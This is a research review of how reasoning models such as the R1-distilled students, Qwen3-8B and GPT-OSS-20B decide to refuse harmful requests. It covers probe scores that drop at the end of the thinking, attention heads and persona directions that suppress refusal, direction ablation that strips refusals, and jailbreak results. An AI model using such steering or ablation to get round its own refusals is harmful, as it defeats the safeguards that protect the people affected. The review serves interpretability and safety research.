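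Fixed tokens like these can make a drop in the refusal signal look more meaningful than it is. The R1 students usually open with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they later refuse, and Yang and colleagues found that in the Llama student these words ranked highest in the deep layers whether or not the model later refused. The model can therefore still refuse after a weak refusal signal at this token. Yin and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the closing tokens.

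Probes trained on the last-layer activation at the first thinking token can still predict whether the final answer will be a refusal. In Ri and colleagues' four main models, these probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 when the researchers scored harmful and harmless prompts separately. A probe that used only the word itself performed close to chance, so the information must come from the activation.

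In these models, the outcome also rarely changed after the first 20% of the chain of thought. When Ri and colleagues sampled eight final answers from that point, the answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. If the same is true of the R1 students, the cliff might be a late sign of an outcome that was already settled.

But the R1 students may be different. Ri and colleagues did not run this test on them, and their main models include Phi-4-Reasoning, which has little or no cliff. Yin and colleagues also found that the students refused more when their thinking was shorter, which suggests that later reasoning can change the outcome.

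### Attention heads that lower the refusal score

The closing tokens are the same in every reply, so any information they hold about a particular request must come from earlier tokens through attention. Each layer has many attention heads, which can carry different information. Yin and colleagues looked for heads that lower the refusal score at the closing tokens.

They took the vector that one head adds to the residual stream, with the layer's other heads set to zero, and applied the probe to it:

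head score = w·(vector added by the head) + b

The constant b is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Since the residual stream is a sum, w·(vector added by the head) is the head's direct contribution to the probe's total. For example, a total of −1 gives a refusal score of 0.27. If one head contributes −2 of that total, removing its contribution would raise the total to 1 and the score to 0.73. This calculation leaves out indirect effects, such as a later layer's response to the vector the head added.

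A small share of attention heads, scattered through the deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads. To test them, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero and rescaled the activations to keep the generated text coherent.

Disabling 10% of heads more than doubled the final refusal score. The team generated answers only with 1% and 3% of heads disabled, because removing more could make the output collapse. Before any intervention, the Llama and Qwen students complied with 32.0% and 31.2% of the requests in JailbreakBench, and with 19.0% and 38.0% of those in WildJailbreak. Disabling 3% of heads, about 31 of the 1,024 in the Llama student, brought harmful compliance below 10%.

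The higher refusal score is almost guaranteed, because the team chose these heads because they lower it. The fall in harmful compliance is better evidence, since Llama Guard 4 judged the answers without using the probe. This fall suggests that the probe detects something at the closing tokens that affects the model's behaviour, which partly answers the doubts about the probe's training data.

This evidence would be much stronger with a few controls, because a damaged model also gives fewer harmful answers. Yin and colleagues do not report the effect of disabling the same number of random heads, or how the ablated models handle harmless requests or ordinary tasks. In a similar experiment, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) disables the heads with the largest direct contribution to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and compares the effect with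 disabling random heads from the same layers.

The ablation also can't show whether the heads suppress refusal itself or the model's recognition of harm, since either would make the model comply. Yong and Bach found that s1.1-7B refused more often when they added back its harmfulness signal, so removing a head that weakens this signal could restore refusal too.

It is also unclear when these heads act. The formula for the ablation scales a head's output at every token, so disabling the head could change the chain of thought as well as the final step. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by keeping the chain of thought fixed and disabling the heads only at the closing tokens.

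Yin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The same head may help with unrelated tasks, and other parts of a network can compensate when researchers disable one. They suggest retraining as a more practical remedy.

### Choosing repair data by the size of the drop

Their method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, looks for training examples on which the model's refusal score falls the most. They call the size of the fall the misalignment score:

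misalignment score = plateau score − final score

A request with a plateau of 0.85 and a final score of 0.20 has a misalignment score of 0.65. A request with a plateau of 0.40 and a final score of 0.10 has a misalignment score of 0.30, so the method would choose the first request before the second.

The researchers started with 40,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak's training set and fine-tuned the R1 students on the 700 with the highest scores, or 1.75% of the data. The figure is 1.7% in the paper's abstract but 1.3% in its introduction. For comparison, the researchers also trained on the full dataset, on examples selected by keywords, and on examples selected by Llama Guard.

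| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, Llama | JailbreakBench, Qwen | WildJailbreak, Llama | WildJailbreak, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full dataset | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword selection | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard selection | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

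The percentages are rates of harmful compliance. Training on the 700 examples removed most of this compliance, though training on the full dataset worked better on every test. The smaller set reduced general ability less. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the Llama student lost 1.0 point and the Qwen student lost 0.7, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 after training on the full dataset.

Without a comparison with 700 random examples, we cannot tell whether selecting the examples with the largest drops helped. Small amounts of safety data can work well without such selection, as Yong and Bach's 50 examples did in s1.1-7B.

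Even if the selection did help, that would not prove that the model first intended to refuse. An example gets a high misalignment score if the probe's output is high during the thinking and low before the answer. If the high output during the thinking reflects harm rather than an intention to refuse, the method selects clearly harmful requests that the model is about to answer. Those would be useful training examples either way.

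Yang and colleagues have better evidence that the R1 students can still refuse. They froze all of a student's existing weights and trained one new token, placed where the thinking begins, on 1,000 safety examples. In the Llama student, the token has 4,096 trainable numbers. Harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 2.2% in that model and from 49.2% to 4.8% in the Qwen student. A token trained the same way but placed before the user's prompt did not help.

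The students must already have had most of what they needed to refuse, since the rest of the network stayed the same. This supports Yin and colleagues' broader view that these models are capable of refusing. The result doesn't establish suppression, because the new token could have worked like an instruction to consider safety rather than by removing a block. The token also made the students more cautious with harmless requests, raising over-refusal on XSTest from 5.2% to 11.6% in the Llama student and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the Qwen student.

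### What the cliff can show about training

Yin and colleagues did not compare the R1 students with their base models or any earlier checkpoint. The students never had a chat model's refusals, and both their refusals and whatever blocks them could have come from the same distillation data. The finished students may suppress refusals, but this evidence can't show that reasoning training suppressed an existing refusal mechanism.

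To test that, researchers need a reasoning model trained from a chat model that refused, such as s1.1-7B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They could train a probe to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, using only harmful requests, and apply it to both models. If a few attention heads lower the probe's refusal score only in the reasoning model, and disabling them at the closing tokens restores refusal, then the reasoning model's training probably created or strengthened this suppression. No study seems to have done this, or to have reproduced the refusal cliff with an independently trained probe.

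### Persona and late blocking in chat models

Chat models provide clearer evidence that refusal can fail after the model has computed it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhong and Li extracted a direction for a compliant persona, a character that answers every question fully and without warnings. One set of system prompts told the model to behave this way, and another told it to refuse, deflect or withhold information. The direction is the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last prompt token.

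They added this direction at layer 20 and tested the models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. They then tried to restore refusal, either by adding the refusal direction or by removing the persona direction with the same kind of ablation that Arditi and colleagues used. Zhong and Li call this removal a knockout and applied it to one layer at a time.

| Intervention | Llama requests refused | Qwen requests refused |
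|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

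The persona almost eliminated refusal in Llama and more than halved it in Qwen. The researchers added it at layer 20, so it could not affect how the earlier layers processed the prompt. Any refusal signal from those layers remained when the model began its answer, but it usually did not produce a refusal. This fits the definition of suppression well. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona controls whether a refusal signal leads to a refusal.

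Removing the persona direction at layer 20 immediately undoes its addition, so this test provides little evidence about where the blocking happens. Removing it at layer 22 brought back most of Llama's refusals and all of Qwen's, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing it at layer 24 restored only about half of the lost refusals in Llama and a sixth in Qwen. Much of the blocking therefore seems to happen between layers 22 and 24.

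The experiments with the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Adding it at layer 14 did not help, while adding it at layer 22 did, which fits a block somewhere between the two layers. But after adding it at layer 14 in Llama, Llama Guard rated 98.1% of the replies unsafe, while another judge found almost no useful harmful information in them. The combination may have disrupted the model.

Fewer refusals did not always mean more harmful answers. With the persona alone, 42.2% of Llama's replies were harmful and 56.2% were neither harmful nor refusals, often because they were incoherent or off topic. The model still answered 50 harmless questions coherently, so the persona had not made it incoherent in general.

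"Persona" may not be the right name for this direction, because the contrasting prompts explicitly told the model to answer or to refuse, much like the prompts behind Yong and Bach's compliance direction. Adding the persona may also cancel some of the refusal signal directly. Zhong and Li argue that it does not simply cancel the signal, since the two directions had a cosine of only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a long enough vector can have a substantial effect even at a low cosine. They added the persona at three times a reference length, so in Llama it pushed against refusal by about 0.54 of that length.

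The persona takes effect in the later layers, whereas the refusal cliff appears at the closing tokens of the thinking. The two could be related, because Yin and colleagues' suppression heads are also in the deeper layers. If those heads write along a compliant-persona direction at the closing tokens, the same kind of block may operate in both cases. Researchers could check this by extracting that direction from an R1 student and measuring how much each head adds along it.

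## Refusal decided in the written chain of thought

Yin and colleagues found that the refusal signal drops at the end of the thinking, but other experiments suggest that whether the model refuses often depends on what it wrote much earlier, sometimes in its first sentence. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, looked for the point that determines whether R1's Llama student refuses. The May 2026 revision, retitled *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, covers four models: the Llama student, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

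A chat model replies right after the prompt, so the activations at the end of the prompt largely determine how likely it is to refuse. A reasoning model first writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning, choosing each one partly at random. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same every time the model receives that prompt, so if it refuses a request on one run and answers it on the next, the difference must come from the tokens it wrote.

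### Holding the chain of thought fixed

Yamaguchi and colleagues had each model write five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers after each chain. Most of their experiments used 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five public collections. For this test they added 500 borderline prompts, because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. GPT-OSS-20B also served as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help). Its scores on a sample of 200 answers were similar to those of GPT-4o-mini.

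The researchers then compared the standard deviation of scores across all the answers to a prompt with the standard deviation across only the answers that follow the same chain of thought. Suppose a model writes two chains for a prompt, and every answer after the first scores 0 while every answer after the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each chain, because the chain determines the score.

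| Model | Average score | Standard deviation given the prompt | Standard deviation given the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's Llama student | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1's Qwen student | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain roughly halved the spread in the two R1 students, and reduced it by 38% in Qwen3-8B and 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. The chain accounts for nearly all the variation between GPT-OSS-20B's answers to the same prompt, but that variation is very small. The first column of standard deviations shows that GPT-OSS-20B nearly always treats a given prompt the same way, while the R1 students are far less consistent.

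Some of the reduction is an effect of small samples. If one of a prompt's 25 answers scores 1 by chance and the rest score 0, the standard deviation over all 25 is about 0.20. Within the five groups of five answers, it is 0.40 for one group and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. That is a fall of about 60%, even though the chain had no influence. The fall in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for this explanation, but the falls in the other models may be partly due to it. Shuffling each prompt's answers between its chains would give the right baseline.

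Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, two of the Llama student's five chains led to full compliance in all ten answers sampled from each, and the other three led to refusal in all ten. Such a clean split would almost never happen by chance. The researchers chose this prompt because its outcome varied, so it shows that the chain can determine whether the model refuses, but not how often it does.

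Models trained specifically to reason about safety can also respond inconsistently to the same request. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small chat models on a stronger model's reasoning about safety policies and sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests that a model failed on its first attempt, more than half of the eight responses were safe.

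### How much each sentence contributes

To find out which sentences in a chain affect the answer, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a resampling method from *Thought Anchors* (2025). They cut the chain after each sentence, let the model continue ten times from that point, and averaged the scores of the answers. If the average changes sharply once a sentence is included, that sentence has changed the likely outcome. *Thought Anchors* used the method on maths problems, where sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty influenced the result more than sentences that carried out a calculation in the Llama model distilled from R1.

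The first sentence of the chain of thought was often enough to decide whether the model refused. For some prompts, the Llama student wrote openings with nearly the same meaning that consistently led to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average changed more gradually as the model worked through the request.

The researchers tested the openings directly by placing them at the start of new chains and sampling 15 answers for each. They also gave the Llama student's openings to the Qwen student, which had the same training data but a different base model. Their detailed results cover 23 openings for five prompts:

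| Average score in the Llama student | Number of openings | Average score in the Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 9 | 0.00 to 0.33 |
| 0.11 to 0.77 | 7 | 0.07 to 1.00 |
| 0.81 to 0.99 | 7 | 0.88 to 1.00 |

The two models' scores correlate at about 0.95 across these openings. Eight of the nine openings that always made the Llama student refuse also produced an average score of 0.07 or less in the Qwen student. All nine referred to the request as a query or as something another person wanted.

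Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the effect transfers because the two students share a teacher, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that many language models would continue an opening that mentions a user in the same way, whoever taught them. Such an opening presents the writer as an assistant considering someone else's request, and refusals are common in text of that kind. Wang and colleagues found that even the Olmo 3 base model's refusals depend heavily on its opening words. Giving the same 23 openings to Qwen3-8B and to the students' base models would separate the two explanations. If the base models responded in the same way, the pattern would predate any reasoning training.

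### Signs of refusal and causes of refusal

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, place the decisive moment slightly later for the same Llama student. They read 30 of its responses to harmful requests and found that every one began by restating the request. In 86.7% of them, the next sentence indicated whether the full response would be safe, by either raising a concern or starting on the task.

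This is compatible with the resampling results, because the wording of the restatement may already make the next sentence likely, even if a reader can first see the outcome only in that next sentence. Zhou and colleagues only observed the sentence, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the opening and measured what followed.

The restatement also contains information that the model doesn't always use. Zhou and colleagues collected 148 restatements from successful jailbreaks of a version of the Llama student trained on STAR-1. When they showed the model only the restatement and asked whether the request was safe, it correctly answered that it was unsafe 80.4% of the time. All 148 requests were harmful, so a model that called every request unsafe would have scored 100%, but the result resembles the stated recognition of harm in s1.1-7B.

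An early feature of the chain of thought can accompany nearly every refusal without causing it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) studied refusals of politically sensitive questions in the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. In 96% of the refusals, the model had ended its thinking immediately. But when the researchers forced it to do this on 100 queries, it refused only three. The empty chain of thought mostly resulted from something the model had already computed from the prompt.

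### Why GPT-OSS-20B may differ

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the contrast between the Llama student and GPT-OSS-20B. A student is trained to imitate finished reasoning, so it may learn to write text that looks like deliberation without learning to let it change the outcome. GPT-OSS-20B was instead trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety policy.

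However, GPT-OSS-20B has 20 billion parameters and the Llama student has 8 billion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training, as the researchers acknowledge. The prompts also differ. The Llama student's high-variance examples include plainly criminal requests, which GPT-OSS-20B refuses consistently. GPT-OSS-20B's examples are therefore more ambiguous, such as a request for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. A model may need several sentences to decide whether to refuse a borderline request, regardless of how it was trained.

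Olmo 3 7B Think would allow a fairer comparison. Its checkpoints after SFT and after reinforcement learning are the same size, and researchers could run the sentence test on both with the same prompts.

Ri and colleagues offer some indirect support for the distillation explanation. They applied several kinds of safety training to the same models and tried to predict the outcome from the activation at the first thinking token. Training on reasoning written by other models, as in STAR-1, lowered the AUROC by 0.11 on average, while training a model on its own reasoning left it about the same. The chain of thought may therefore determine more of the outcome when a model is trained on another model's reasoning. However, these were safety datasets and small training runs, and the methods differed in other ways.

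### What the model has computed before it starts writing

Ri and colleagues' first-token probes worked well in both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, and are the main evidence against the view that the written chain of thought determines whether a model refuses. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points between the user's request and the start of the reply. Accuracy was low through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in chat models.

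The sentences in the chain usually made little difference either. Ri and colleagues looked for places where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15% to 34% of chains contained such a switch, and 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the final answer. About three-quarters of the switches came when the outcome was already almost certain. Those that had a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text implied.

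These results conflict with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues less than they seem to. Ri and colleagues mostly asked which prompts a model refuses, and a probe can do well at this if the prompt usually settles the outcome. The low standard deviations for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B suggest that it does. The resampling experiments used the unusual prompts that the same model refuses on some runs and answers on others. No probe at the end of the prompt could predict those differences, because the activations there are identical on every run. The chain of thought decides these close cases, and the R1 students have more of them, so their chains matter more.

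Reasoning models also seem to make other choices before they write about them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted from activations whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it generated its first reasoning token. Adding or subtracting the corresponding direction changed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model often justified the new choice in its chain of thought.

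That steering test matters because a probe may predict refusals accurately using a signal that has little effect on them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares six ways of finding a direction for refusals of questions a model can't answer. One probe separated refusals from other replies as well as any other method, but steering with its direction had the least effect. Ri and colleagues did not steer with their first-token probes, so they have shown that the outcome can be predicted at the first token, but haven't shown that the signal the probes use causes it.

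*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested predictors later in the chain, comparing probes trained on the activation at the end of each sentence with classifiers that read the text. For s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, the probe had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 69.1, compared with 52.1 for the best text method. The gap was smaller in the R1 students, with scores of 58.0 and 52.4 for the Llama student. On a second measure, which considers all thresholds, a text classifier beat the probe in the Llama student, 61.1 to 54.2. This is consistent with the Llama student's refusals depending unusually heavily on the wording of its chain of thought.

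### Refusal directions in reasoning models

If a model decides some refusals in its chain of thought, researchers may need to look for the refusal direction there as well as at the end of the prompt. In the first version of their paper, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the Llama student's activations on harmful requests it refused with those on harmful requests it answered. The two groups overlapped at the end of the prompt but separated clearly in the first 150 tokens of thinking. The difference was largest where the model wrote about legal or ethical problems, so they called this difference the caution direction.

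Changing activations only during the chain of thought was almost as effective as changing them everywhere. On harmful requests that the model normally answered, adding the caution direction at every token lowered the average score from 0.93 to 0.24, and adding it only during the chain of thought lowered it to 0.34. The chain of thought can therefore control the answer, but this test doesn't show whether the effect comes from its text or its activations, because the intervention changes both.

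For the revised version, the researchers computed two directions in each of the four models. The first comes from comparing prompts that the model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered, using activations at the end of the prompt. The second comes from comparing chains of thought that always led to refusal with chains that always led to compliance, using activations averaged over the whole chain. All the prompts were harmful or borderline, so harm should contribute less to these directions than to directions computed from harmful and ordinary requests.

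They then ablated each direction on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused. Higher scores mean that the refusal depended more on the direction:

| Model | Average score after ablating the end-of-prompt direction | After ablating the chain-of-thought direction |
|---|---|---|
| R1's Llama student | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| R1's Qwen student | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

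In the Llama student, the chain-of-thought direction had a much larger effect than the direction from the end of the prompt. In the other three models, the end-of-prompt direction had at least as much effect.

The results were also less uniform than in most chat models. In Qwen3-8B, many answers still scored low under either ablation, and in GPT-OSS-20B many did after ablation of the chain-of-thought direction. On a larger set of 487 prompts, the share counted as refused fell to about 10% or less in every model. However, this measure averaged the scores for each prompt, so a prompt with half its answers refused and half fully compliant would score 0.5 and count as not refused. Ablation can also leave most refusals in place in a chat model, as it did in Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt.

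Ablation also did more damage. After the researchers removed the chain-of-thought direction, the four models did worse on three difficult reasoning tests, with two exceptions, typically losing 5% to 30% of their original score. In GPT-OSS-20B, ablating the end-of-prompt direction left 40% of responses unfinished, up from 2%. The researchers scored unfinished responses as 0, which explains most of the gap between the model's average of 0.56 and full compliance, because the finished responses all scored high. The model's refusals therefore depended heavily on this direction, but a model that leaves so many responses unfinished isn't working normally.

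Ablation did little damage to Arditi and colleagues' chat models. Ablating the chain-of-thought direction may do more because the direction is averaged over whole chains of reasoning. Chains that end in refusal probably contain more checking and reconsidering, which also help with hard problems. The choice of test also matters, because easier questions might not have revealed the damage.

Refusal in larger models may involve several directions. A blog post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, reports that removing several directions stopped refusals in Qwen3 8B and 14B, but removing one did not. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that a single direction controlled refusal in Qwen3-14B, after a search for the most effective layer and token. How many directions seem necessary may therefore depend partly on how well researchers choose the first one.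 *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) describes a related direction, separate from the one for refusal, that controls whether R1's Qwen student cuts its thinking short on sensitive topics.

### Relocation, or an old signal read at more points

The Llama student, a reasoning model, refuses differently from typical chat models. A direction from its chain of thought has a large effect on refusal, while the direction from the end of the prompt, where chat models carry their refusal signal, has a limited effect. This difference doesn't show that training moved the decision, because the student was trained from a base model and had no chat model's refusal mechanism to relocate. To show that, researchers would have to run the same tests on s1.1-7B and the chat model it came from.

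In the other three models, refusal depends on the end-of-prompt direction at least as much as on the other one. This fits better with a signal that is present at the end of the prompt and still used during the thinking. It doesn't show that the decision is complete before the thinking starts, because ablation removes a direction at every token, and the model could use the same signal again whenever it writes about whether to help.

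Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the end-of-prompt and chain-of-thought directions generally had low cosine similarity, so ablating one should leave most of a signal along the other. If each direction could produce a refusal by itself, removing one should have changed little. The two are more likely to be partly successive steps. The signal from the prompt makes cautious reasoning more likely, and cautious reasoning makes refusal more likely, so a break at either step can prevent the refusal. Researchers could test this inference by ablating the end-of-prompt direction only at the prompt tokens and checking whether the signal along the chain-of-thought direction also falls.

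The written reasoning may still affect refusal independently of the activations. The variance test can't establish this, because a model computes its activations from the text, so fixing the text of a chain also fixes every activation along it. Separating their effects requires changing either the text or the activations while holding the other constant. Yang and colleagues did this in *Beyond a Single Direction* with the Llama model distilled from R1, and found that the written reasoning and the activations each account for part of the refusal decision.

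A direction averaged over the chain of thought may also partly represent what the model has just written. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, warns that activations read after an explanation may contain information copied from it. The caution direction is most active on cautious wording, so it could be a representation of that wording. If so, the important step would be writing the cautious words, and the direction would be how the model reads them back when it answers.

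Behaviour from before the reasoning training can also reappear on some runs. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each response's final activation in the trained model with the starting model's activation for the same text. The two were more similar for unsafe responses than for safe ones. Choosing the least similar of eight responses reduced harmful compliance by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, while choosing at random made almost no difference. They conclude that the unsafe responses come from the starting model. The similarity could instead reflect the text itself, since a refusal with policy reasoning is the kind of text that the training changed most. In either case, the new way of refusing seems to coexist with older behaviour, and the words sampled early in a response may determine which one the model follows.

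### An early decision and a late drop

The opening sentence can determine whether the model refuses even if the refusal signal falls only at the end of the thinking, because the two experiments measure different things. Resampling measures how likely the model is to refuse when it continues from a given point, while Yin and colleagues' probe may respond mainly to harm until the closing tokens.

Suppose the Llama student begins with words that nearly always lead to compliance, then writes several paragraphs noting that the request is illegal. The refusal score would stay high through those paragraphs and fall just before the answer, so the cliff would be where the probe detects a decision made earlier.

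The R1 students refuse more often when their thinking is shortened, which complicates this account because it means the later text also affects whether they refuse. But an opening can settle the outcome by making particular later sentences likely, such as a plan for the answer or an excuse for giving it. Cutting the chain before those sentences appear removes some of the opening's effect.

The attention heads that lower the refusal score could belong to the same process. They may carry the plan or the excuse from earlier text to the closing tokens, in which case they pass on a decision instead of overriding one. Researchers could test this by applying the probe to chains from prompts that the Llama student sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. If the score drops only after openings that lead to compliance, and disabling the heads at the closing tokens has little effect while the text stays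 fixed, the decision was probably made in the text. If disabling them restores refusal even after those openings, the heads also suppress refusal at the end of the chain.
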